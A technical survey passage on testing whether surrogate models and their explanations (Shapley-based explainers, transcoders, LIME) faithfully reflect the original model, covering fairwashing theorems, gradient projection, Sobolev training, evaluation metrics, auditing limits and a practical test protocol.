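Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, turn this picture into a theorem. Let the data lie on a smooth surface $S$ with $d$ dimensions, inside an input space with $D$ dimensions. Take any classifier $g$ with bounded slopes and any target map $h$, such as a picture of the number 42. Then there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that equals $g$ everywhere on $S$ and whose gradient satisfies

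$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\nabla_i\tilde g(x)-h_i(x)\big)^2\ \le\ \frac dD\qquad\text{for all }x\in S.$$

The theorem first rescales the slopes and the target so that no component exceeds 0.5. It also covers two related methods, one that multiplies the gradient by the input and one that passes relevance backwards through the layers.

To build $\tilde g$, describe each point near the surface by $d$ coordinates $u$ along it and $D-d$ coordinates $w$ leading away from it, with $w=0$ on the surface. Then set

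$$\tilde g(u,w)=g(u)+\sum_j h_j(u)\,w_j.$$

The added sum is zero on the surface, so the outputs match there, but the slope in each direction $w_j$ equals the chosen $h_j$. On a curved surface this works only patch by patch, so the proof blends the patches with smooth weights that add up to 1. The $d$ slopes along the surface don't change, and each contributes at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, which gives the bound.

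If realistic images varied in 30 of their 3,072 directions, the mean squared error would be below 0.01. That bound could still allow a map that looks nothing like its target, because a target that highlights one pixel in a hundred at full strength has a mean square of only 0.0025. In any case, the map could vary freely in the other 3,042 directions.

Anders and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an imaginary bank that scores loan applicants by sex and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds the tax each applicant paid, which is always 40 percent of income, and changes the weights to 0.9 for sex, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Together, the income and tax terms still contribute 0.1 times income, so every applicant gets the same score as before, but the explanation now highlights income and tax instead of sex.

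The new explanation accurately describes the new model. If a clerk recorded a tax of 0.41 for an income of 1, the new model's score would fall by 10, while the old model's score would stay the same because it ignores tax. Even though the two models agree on all applicants, an explanation of one should not be read as an explanation of the other.

For neural networks, Anders and colleagues trained the second model as a surrogate, with one loss term for matching the original's outputs and another for making its explanations match a target map shaped like the number 42. They used CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. On test images, the similarity between the explanations and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The mean squared difference between the two models' outputs was about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single manipulated network gave misleading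 explanations under the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, and integrated gradients.

Requiring the models to be smooth would not prevent this. The bank's scores are linear before they are converted to probabilities, so their slope is constant.

### Keeping only the directions in the data

Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface the data lie on. Two functions that are equal on a surface have equal slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical. In the bank example, the data vary in sex and along a direction that combines income and tax. Projecting either model's weights gives 0.9 for sex, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax, which makes the discrimination visible again.

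The projection also gives some credit to tax, which the first model doesn't use, just as conditional Shapley values give credit to a copied feature.

Finding the directions takes a lot of work for images. For the greyscale datasets, Anders and colleagues fitted a plane through each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 was too sparse for this method, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and took the directions from it. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they describe ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging. The projected explanations were considerably harder to manipulate, even when the attacker trained against them directly.

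The repair relies on the two models agreeing exactly along the surface. If the surrogate is only close to the original, the two can still differ by a rapid oscillation along the surface, which projection would not remove. A guarantee for projected gradients therefore still needs the smoothness condition, but only for directions in which the data vary.

### Training on the derivatives as well

A more direct reply is to train the surrogate to match the original model's slopes. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) penalizes differences between the two models' derivatives as well as their outputs. When applied at real data points, the derivative penalty covers all input directions, including those that lead away from the data, so it would penalize both the sine wave and the bank's second model.

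Results from numerical optimisation suggest that training a surrogate on derivatives as well as values can matter a great deal. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) uses small networks as local surrogates for a function being minimised. The method uses the surrogate to choose each step, then checks the step against the true function before accepting it. Over 117 test problems, the acceptance rate was 70 percent with surrogates trained on values and derivatives and 15 percent with surrogates trained on values alone, using the same network and number of training iterations. A surrogate trained only on values can fit the sampled values well and still give directions that don't lower the true function.

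For classifiers, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. The full table of slopes, called the Jacobian, has one entry for each pair of input number and class. A 224-by-224 colour image and 1,000 classes give about 150 million entries per image. Sobolev training can avoid building the whole table by comparing slopes along a random direction, but *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023) reports that even this can take a great deal of computation for language models with large vocabularies. Sobolev training also requires the original model's derivatives, which a user of a commercial interface doesn't have.

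Matching two models' derivatives at training points doesn't constrain their slopes between those points unless both models are smooth. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) also calls the common belief that extra gradient data must help "folklore", and notes that theory had not yet established which prediction problems benefit.

Derivative matching has a further problem when the surrogate is trained on masked inputs. If the features in the copied-feature example vary continuously, the original model's slope with respect to $x_2$ is zero, but the best surrogate responds to $x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is hidden. Matching the original's slope would pull the surrogate away from the conditional average that the rest of its loss trains it to predict. Derivative matching therefore suits surrogates that receive the full input, and would need a different target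 in ViT Shapley or AutoGnothi.

### The same function, computed differently

Two models can have identical outputs and slopes but use different mechanisms. For example, one model can compute the absolute value of $x$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, with one unit for positive inputs and one for negative. Another can compute it as $x+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which passes the input through and corrects it when it is negative. The two formulas have the same value for every $x$ and the same slope everywhere except 0, where the slope is undefined.

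This matters for transcoders, which researchers use to trace a language model's computation. A transcoder is a wide network trained to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input, with only a few of its units, called features, active at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built replacement models by substituting transcoders for the original layers, then diagrammed how the features influence each other. These diagrams describe the replacement model, so researchers still have to argue that they also describe the original.

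Olah gives a small example of two models that produce matching outputs in different ways. The original layer returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using two units per number. A transcoder trained on random, mostly zero inputs recovers those units almost exactly. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs the same list, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, and the transcoder developed an extra feature that responds to $p$ as a whole and outputs $p$. Using one active feature instead of three lowers the penalty on activity, but the original layer has no unit for $p$ and processes each number separately.

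The original layer and such a feature can give the same output at $p$ but have different slopes there. Near $p$, the feature might multiply $p$ by $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which equals 1 at $p$. If the first input number falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers, while the feature returns 0.9 for all three.

Adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, estimated with random directions, removed the memorised feature but slightly distorted a few others. Olah cautions that a transcoder can artificially reduce the penalty by adding barely active features with steep slopes, and that the original Jacobian may itself contain side effects of packing many features into few neurons, which an explanation should leave out. The absolute-value formulas show another limit. Slopes are properties of the function, so matching them rules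 out a faulty copy of the function but can't distinguish between two correct ways of computing it.

Requiring the surrogate to match the original model after every layer narrows the range of mechanisms it can use. Similarly, two sorting methods that produced the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same method. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this constraint, because a feature that reads from an early layer can write directly to the outputs of all later layers.

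*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) describes two models that produce the same outputs through different steps. The original is a logical model that takes four inputs and checks whether the first two differ and the last two also differ. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. The other model is a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly using eight first-layer features that act as a lookup table, and no second-layer features. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original model, which shows that it does compute its answer in two steps. An ordinary transcoder for each layer found both steps.

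They trace the shortcut to the training penalty, which increases little when an active feature writes to more layers. Under the usual penalty, a feature that writes equally to $N$ layers is penalized about $\sqrt N$ times as much as one that writes to a single layer, while $N$ separate features would be penalized $N$ times as much. Penalizing each layer separately would remove this advantage. They had not tested this, and a reader who tried it on another model reported little change in how unevenly the features were spread over the layers.

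For real language models the evidence is indirect. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, completes a well-known software licence with the word "sell". Ordinary transcoders showed general features for lists of verbs combined with some memorised text, while the cross-layer version showed almost pure memorisation. The verb features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists and to none of 20 controls, which suggests that they are real. But nobody knows the true computation, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be right.

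One reader objected that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. By that standard, which is reasonable for many purposes, mechanistic faithfulness would mean output agreement over a wider set of inputs. But this isn't enough for someone who wants to know what happens when an engineer edits or disables part of the original model, because an edit changes the steps the model uses to compute its output.

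### What does ordinary training produce?

Olah planted a repeated input, and Anders and colleagues trained for a false explanation, so these counterexamples don't show what happens when nobody is trying to mislead. No ordinary surrogate will produce Anders and colleagues' 42 by accident. But training leaves the same directions unconstrained in ordinary surrogates too, and the surrogate's gradient still takes some value along them.

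In transcoders, much of the difference between explanations seems to come from the random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point. About 31 percent of features had a close match in the other run when the transcoders had 32,000 features, but only about 2 percent did when they had a million. In one of the two training set-ups, many of the features that didn't correspond to an individual neuron also stayed fairly close to their initial random directions. Similarly, the linear students of Phuong and Lampert kept their initial weights in every direction that the data did not cover.

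The slopes matched poorly too. Publicly released transcoders for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means two Jacobians point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. Nearly all of that score came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the original layer, and the remaining features scored about 0.05 on their own. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the match appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. The paper's alternative, which switches on whole linear maps instead of single features, matched the slopes substantially better.

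Matching a layer's output more accurately does not always preserve the model's predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active of a layer's original neurons and trained a linear correction for their combined output. This replacement reproduced the layer's output less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the language model's final predictions closer to those of the original model.

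A transcoder trained in the ordinary way can still find parts that the model uses. In an arithmetic test on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the transcoder's neuron-like features cut accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

A worst-case guarantee goes somewhat further than average agreement. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compute a certified limit on a stand-in's error across a region around a sentence, built to include versions with synonyms. The smoothness argument needs this kind of guarantee. Training to reduce this limit lowered it by about 90 percent for a stand-in that reconstructs GPT-2's activations at one layer. But they could prove that only two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They attribute this mostly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21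 percent of the sentences in which they replaced one word with a synonym.

AutoGnothi's surrogate shares much of the original network's computation because it uses that network's activations. But the side network can use them differently from the original's output layer. For example, it could predict "parachute" from patches of sky that the output layer does not use.

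## How can the faithfulness of a surrogate's explanation be tested?

Researchers most often test feature scores by removing the features in order of importance and tracking the prediction. ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi both rely on such tests.

### Insertion and deletion scores

A good ranking of patches gives a high insertion score, because the class probability rises early as patches are added, and a low deletion score, because it falls early as they are removed.

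*Gnothi Seauton* reports these scores for ViT-base on 1,000 ImageNette images. LRP, the best of the other methods on deletion, passes relevance backwards through the layers.

| Ranking from | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGnothi | 0.9874 ± 0.0265 | 0.7954 ± 0.2294 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.9839 ± 0.0375 | 0.8121 ± 0.1768 |
| LRP | 0.9677 ± 0.0623 | 0.8393 ± 0.1866 |
| random order | 0.9578 ± 0.0790 | 0.9584 ± 0.0764 |

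AutoGnothi has the best score in both columns, but its lead over ViT Shapley is small. If the spreads are standard deviations over the images, both gaps are about two standard errors. The insertion test also leaves little room for improvement, because a random order already reaches 0.958.

The same method can get quite different scores in different papers. Covert and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.691 for ViT Shapley, while the table gives 0.812, also with ViT-base on ImageNette. That difference is seven times the gap between ViT Shapley and AutoGnothi. The surrogate may be one cause, because both papers use one to compute the curves.

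### Why these scores are circular

These tests use a surrogate's predictions, and the explainer also learned its scores from a surrogate. A good deletion score therefore shows that the explainer ranks patches by their effect on the surrogate, but it provides little evidence about the original model.

In the running example, suppose a bad surrogate has confused the two features, so that it returns 0.9 or 0.1 according to $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$. For the input (1, 1), its Shapley values are (0, 0.4) when they should be (0.4, 0). If we remove $x_2$ first, the surrogate's output drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and stays there, which gives a deletion score of 0.633 (lower is better). The correct order, with $x_1$ first, gets a worse score of 0.767. If we use the original model's conditional averages instead of the surrogate's outputs, the correct order scores 0.633 and the wrong order scores 0.767.

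Insertion and deletion test only the ranking of the patches, so Covert and colleagues also test the scores themselves. They remove random sets of patches and correlate the drop in probability with the total score of the removed patches. The metric is called sensitivity-n when all the sets have the same size $n$, and faithfulness when the sizes vary. Both metrics use the surrogate's predictions, so they are circular too.

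The faithfulness metric can also give a high score to an explanation that ranks patches poorly. On ImageNette, SmoothGrad did slightly worse than a random order on insertion, but its faithfulness of 0.703 was statistically indistinguishable from ViT Shapley's 0.711. The likely reason is that SmoothGrad's scores are all positive here. Removing more patches therefore always raises the total score of the removed patches, and it usually lowers the probability of the true class, so the total correlates with the drop in probability even if the scores are assigned to the wrong patches. The results for the other classes support this reading. Removing patches tends to raise their probabilities, and SmoothGrad's correlation falls to −0.683, while ViT Shapley's is 0.672.

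### A separate evaluator

To reduce the circularity, Covert and colleagues repeated the removal test using predictions from other models. They removed between 1 and 182 patches from each test image, most important first, and measured how quickly accuracy fell.

One of these models was a separate evaluator trained directly on masked images. ViT Shapley still beat every baseline, as it had when the surrogate supplied the predictions. Covert and colleagues then tried ROAR, which erases the most important patches from the training images as well and trains a new classifier on what is left. Here several baselines beat ViT Shapley. They attribute this to leakage. If an explanation picks out the object exactly, erasing those patches leaves a hole in the object's shape, which the new classifier can learn to recognise. When they removed the positional embeddings, which give a transformer the location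 of each patch, accuracy again fell fastest with ViT Shapley when few patches were erased.

The separate evaluator avoids the circularity, but it has no connection to the original model. It measures whether the chosen patches are informative about the true class, so it would give a high score to an explanation that highlights the sky around a parachute even if the original classifier did not use the sky.

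A closer check would be to train another surrogate on the original model's outputs, with a different random start and preferably a different architecture, and use its predictions in the test. This would reveal peculiarities of one surrogate, but not errors that both share.

### Comparing explanations of both models

A more direct test is to explain the surrogate and the original with the same method and measure the distance between the two explanations. *Beyond Prediction Similarity* (Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral, 2023) does this with a metric called ShapGAP, which measures the distance between the two models' vectors of SHAP scores for each input in a dataset and averages the results. The distance can be either the ordinary (Euclidean) distance or the cosine distance, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

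The test used two kinds of surrogate that people can read, logistic regression and small decision trees, on records of 569 breast tumours and 1,000 credit applicants. On both datasets, logistic regression reproduced more of the black box's predictions than the trees did, but its SHAP scores were much further from the black box's, so choosing a surrogate by output agreement would have produced the least faithful explanations.

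Part of that gap may come from a difference in units. By default, the standard SHAP software explains logistic regression in log-odds and random forests in probabilities. Unless the researchers converted them to the same units, the Euclidean distance would be large even for two similar models. The cosine version is less sensitive to this mismatch.

ShapGAP also needs SHAP scores for the original model, which may take too much computation. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) study simulations of a hybrid-electric aircraft and of urban segregation. They consider SHAP intractable for a computationally demanding simulator because it needs thousands of evaluations per explained input. Instead, they compare the explanations of several surrogates with each other, because surrogates that predict equally well can attribute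 their predictions to different features.

The consistency score is based on NDCG, a measure from web search. In its usual form, NDCG lists the features in one model's order, credits each with its importance in the other model, and gives less weight to lower places in the list. A perfect match scores 1. The score is lenient, since a surrogate that ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$ in the running example would still get 0.63. It also uses absolute values, so reversing the sign of every feature's importance would not lower it.

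If two surrogates give different explanations, at least one must be wrong about the simulator, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because surrogates that learn from the same few simulator runs can make the same mistake. Saves and colleagues suggest rerunning the real simulator on selected inputs as a further check.

### Four levels of agreement between language models

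Chlenski and colleagues carried out the largest direct comparison, with eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main task was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and used the resulting change in the log-odds of "true" against "false" as that sentence's attribution. This method requires only output probabilities, which some commercial interfaces return.

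The table gives the median squared correlation ($r^2$) between pairs of models at each level. The mechanistic rows cover only the five models whose internals the researchers could read.

| Level | What the test compares | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Attribution | change in log-odds when a sentence is deleted | 0.451 |
| Mechanistic | average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
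| Mechanistic | size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic | alignment of that change with the answer | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | surrogate's attention with the other model's attributions | 0.002 |

Shuffling the attributions gave an $r^2$ of 0.175, and recomputing them for the same model gave at least 0.913. The median of 0.451 is therefore well above chance, but too low to be explained by measurement noise alone.

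Attention predicted almost nothing about which sentences affected the other model's answer, even though it is very similar across models. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion" because measurements that require access to a model's internals were less informative than deleting sentences and observing the output.

Across seven settings with four sets of questions, predictions agreed more than attributions did in 360 of 385 comparisons, or 93.5 percent. The gap was especially wide for single-word deletions from the BoolQ prompts, with medians of 0.719 for predictions and 0.168 for attributions.

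Much of the agreement on predictions in these figures is only agreement on the answer. Two competent models give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, which produces a strong correlation even if their confidence varies independently within each group. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the median for predictions fell to 0.498, close to the 0.428 for attributions. Among those that both models answered correctly, the median was lower for predictions (0.214) than for attributions (0.559). Output agreement over a mixed set of inputs therefore partly measures how easy the questions are.

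Results also vary widely between prompts, which an average does not show. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent by chance and 63 percent for a baseline that counted shared words. On the other prompts, Qwen succeeded only 47 percent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it was a good guide to GPT-4o.

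None of these models was trained to imitate another, so a surrogate trained to imitate the original may do better. For such a surrogate, $r^2$ is also too weak a test because it ignores scale and sign. A surrogate whose log-odds were half as large as the original's, or equal in size but opposite in sign, would score a perfect 1.

### Which inputs, and compared with what?

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, addresses scale and sign by comparing the surrogate with a simple reference predictor $r$. Let $D(g,f)$ be the average squared difference between the probabilities of $g$ and $f$ over a stated distribution of inputs. The skill of the surrogate is

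$$1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}.$$

The score is 1 if the surrogate matches the original model perfectly, 0 if it does as well as the reference, and negative if it does worse. A natural reference is a model that always returns the original model's average output.

The skill score reveals a bad surrogate that the loss alone can miss. In the variant of the running example where the original model returns 0.6 or 0.4, a surrogate that swaps the two values has a low loss of 0.051 nats. Its squared error on unmasked inputs is 0.04, compared with 0.01 for always answering 0.5, so its skill is −3. On masked inputs, even the best surrogate has a skill below 1 because of the loss floor.

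Skill also depends on the choice of inputs. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, chose 50 inputs near its decision boundary, and fitted a logistic surrogate around each one. Over the whole neighbourhood, the mean squared error was 0.054 and the skill was 0.74. Within 0.3 units of the input being explained, the error was 0.109 and the skill was only 0.26. Only 4.3 percent of the test points fell that close, so they hardly affected the overall figures.

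The generated inputs may also be impossible. Burger perturbed US census records with random noise, and 73 percent of the results broke a physical constraint, mostly because they had a negative capital gain or loss. Many people have zero for both, and symmetric noise then has a three in four chance of making at least one negative. Preserving correlations between features did not help, but drawing from similar real records avoided the problem completely.

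Another experiment measured how much an explanation can change while output agreement stays the same. It used LIME, which fits a linear model to a black box's outputs around one input. For each of 250 census records, Burger fitted this linear model to nearby real records, then shuffled the values of some or all features among those records and fitted it again. The squared error on held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the most important feature changed in 16 to 20 percent of cases. Drawing a new sample alone changed it in 8 percent of cases, so about half of the changes could be sampling noise.

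### What an outside auditor can't check

All of these tests require choosing which inputs to send to the original model. Rejected job applicants who pool their decisions and explanations cannot do that. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyzes how many cases such a group would need to check the explanations.

In their setting, each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the classifier inside it. The auditor receives $n$ random inputs with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate how often the rule is wrong on more than a chosen share of its region. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region, and $\epsilon$ the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances. For any auditing method, there is a classifier and a set of explanations on which the estimate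 is wrong with probability at least one third whenever

$$n\ \le\ \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fixed positive constants. For small $\epsilon$, the auditor needs data roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, because checking a rule requires several inputs to land in its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method that succeeds with about that many.

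The regions can be tiny when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the classifier separates the middle sphere from the other two. If a linear rule is wrong on less than a sixth of the data in a ball centered on a point of the outer sphere, that ball contains at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of all data. With 20 features, that is at most about one input in 1.2 billion.

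This theorem does not cover Shapley values, because they do not come with a region or a local rule. That also makes them harder to audit from outside, since it is less clear what a wrong Shapley value would imply about other people's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access to the model.

### Certifying a region with queries

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, use query access to search for the largest cube around an input within which an explanation stays accurate to a chosen standard. Their algorithm samples points in a cube and compares the explanation's output with the model's at each point. If every point passes, it tries a larger cube, and if one fails, it tries a smaller one. The most refined version concentrates its queries around the points that came closest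 to failing.

The certificate is probabilistic. If the explanation fails on 1 percent of a cube, 500 random queries have a 0.7 percent chance of missing every failure. If it fails on one millionth of the cube, the same 500 queries will almost certainly miss every failure, and lowering that chance to 1 percent takes about 4.6 million queries. Adaptive sampling can improve these odds when failures cluster, but the user does not know in advance how rare the failures are.

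Testing a surrogate on a few hundred random masks is enough to estimate its average error for one image, but it cannot rule out large errors on a small share of the $2^{196}$ possible masks.

### A test protocol

If a user has an image surrogate like those in ViT Shapley or AutoGnothi and can query the original model, they can use the following procedure, which combines these tests with the properties of the best surrogate.

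1. State the claim before testing. Decide whether the scores should reflect conditional or interventional averages. Choose the population of images and the largest acceptable error.

2. Compare the models on whole images, where the loss floor is zero. Report the KL divergence and the skill against a constant prediction, both overall and within each predicted class. Include a separate sample of images like the ones that users will want explained, such as borderline cases and mistakes.

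3. Check the empty mask. The surrogate's output for a fully hidden image should equal the original model's average output over the data. With 1,000 images, the standard error of that average is at most 0.016.

4. Check the other masks by grouping. Mask held-out images at random and collect those to which the surrogate gives a class a probability of about 0.3. The original model's average probability for that class on the same images, unmasked, should also be about 0.3. This works because the best surrogate returns a conditional average, and it doesn't require knowing the loss floor. The surrogate that confused $x_1$ and $x_2$ fails, since the original model averages 0.5 wherever the surrogate returns 0.9. A surrogate that always returned 0.5 would pass, so this check needs to accompany the comparison on whole images.

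5. Check the explainer against the surrogate. For a few dozen images, estimate the surrogate's Shapley values by sampling many masks, and measure how far the explainer's scores are from them.

6. Compare explanations of both models. Divide each image into ten regions, which have only 1,024 combinations, so exact Shapley values are affordable. Compute them in three ways: for the surrogate with hidden regions masked, for the surrogate with hidden regions filled from other photographs, and for the original model with the same fillings. With 50 fillings per combination, the original model needs about 51,000 queries per image. A difference between the two surrogate versions comes from the way of hiding regions, and may show credit for patches of sky that the classifier ignores. A difference between the two filled versions comes from the models. Since filled images are unrealistic, repeat the comparison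 with another kind of filling before blaming the surrogate.

7. Measure the noise. Repeat the calculation with new random fillings to see how well an explanation agrees with itself, and compare scores from unrelated images to see how much agreement arises by chance. If possible, train the surrogate again from another random start and check whether the explanations survive.

8. Count failures as well as averaging errors. If 300 randomly chosen images all stay within the error limit, the user can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of images from the same population exceed it. That figure does not carry over to a different population or to an updated version of the original model, so either change calls for a new test.
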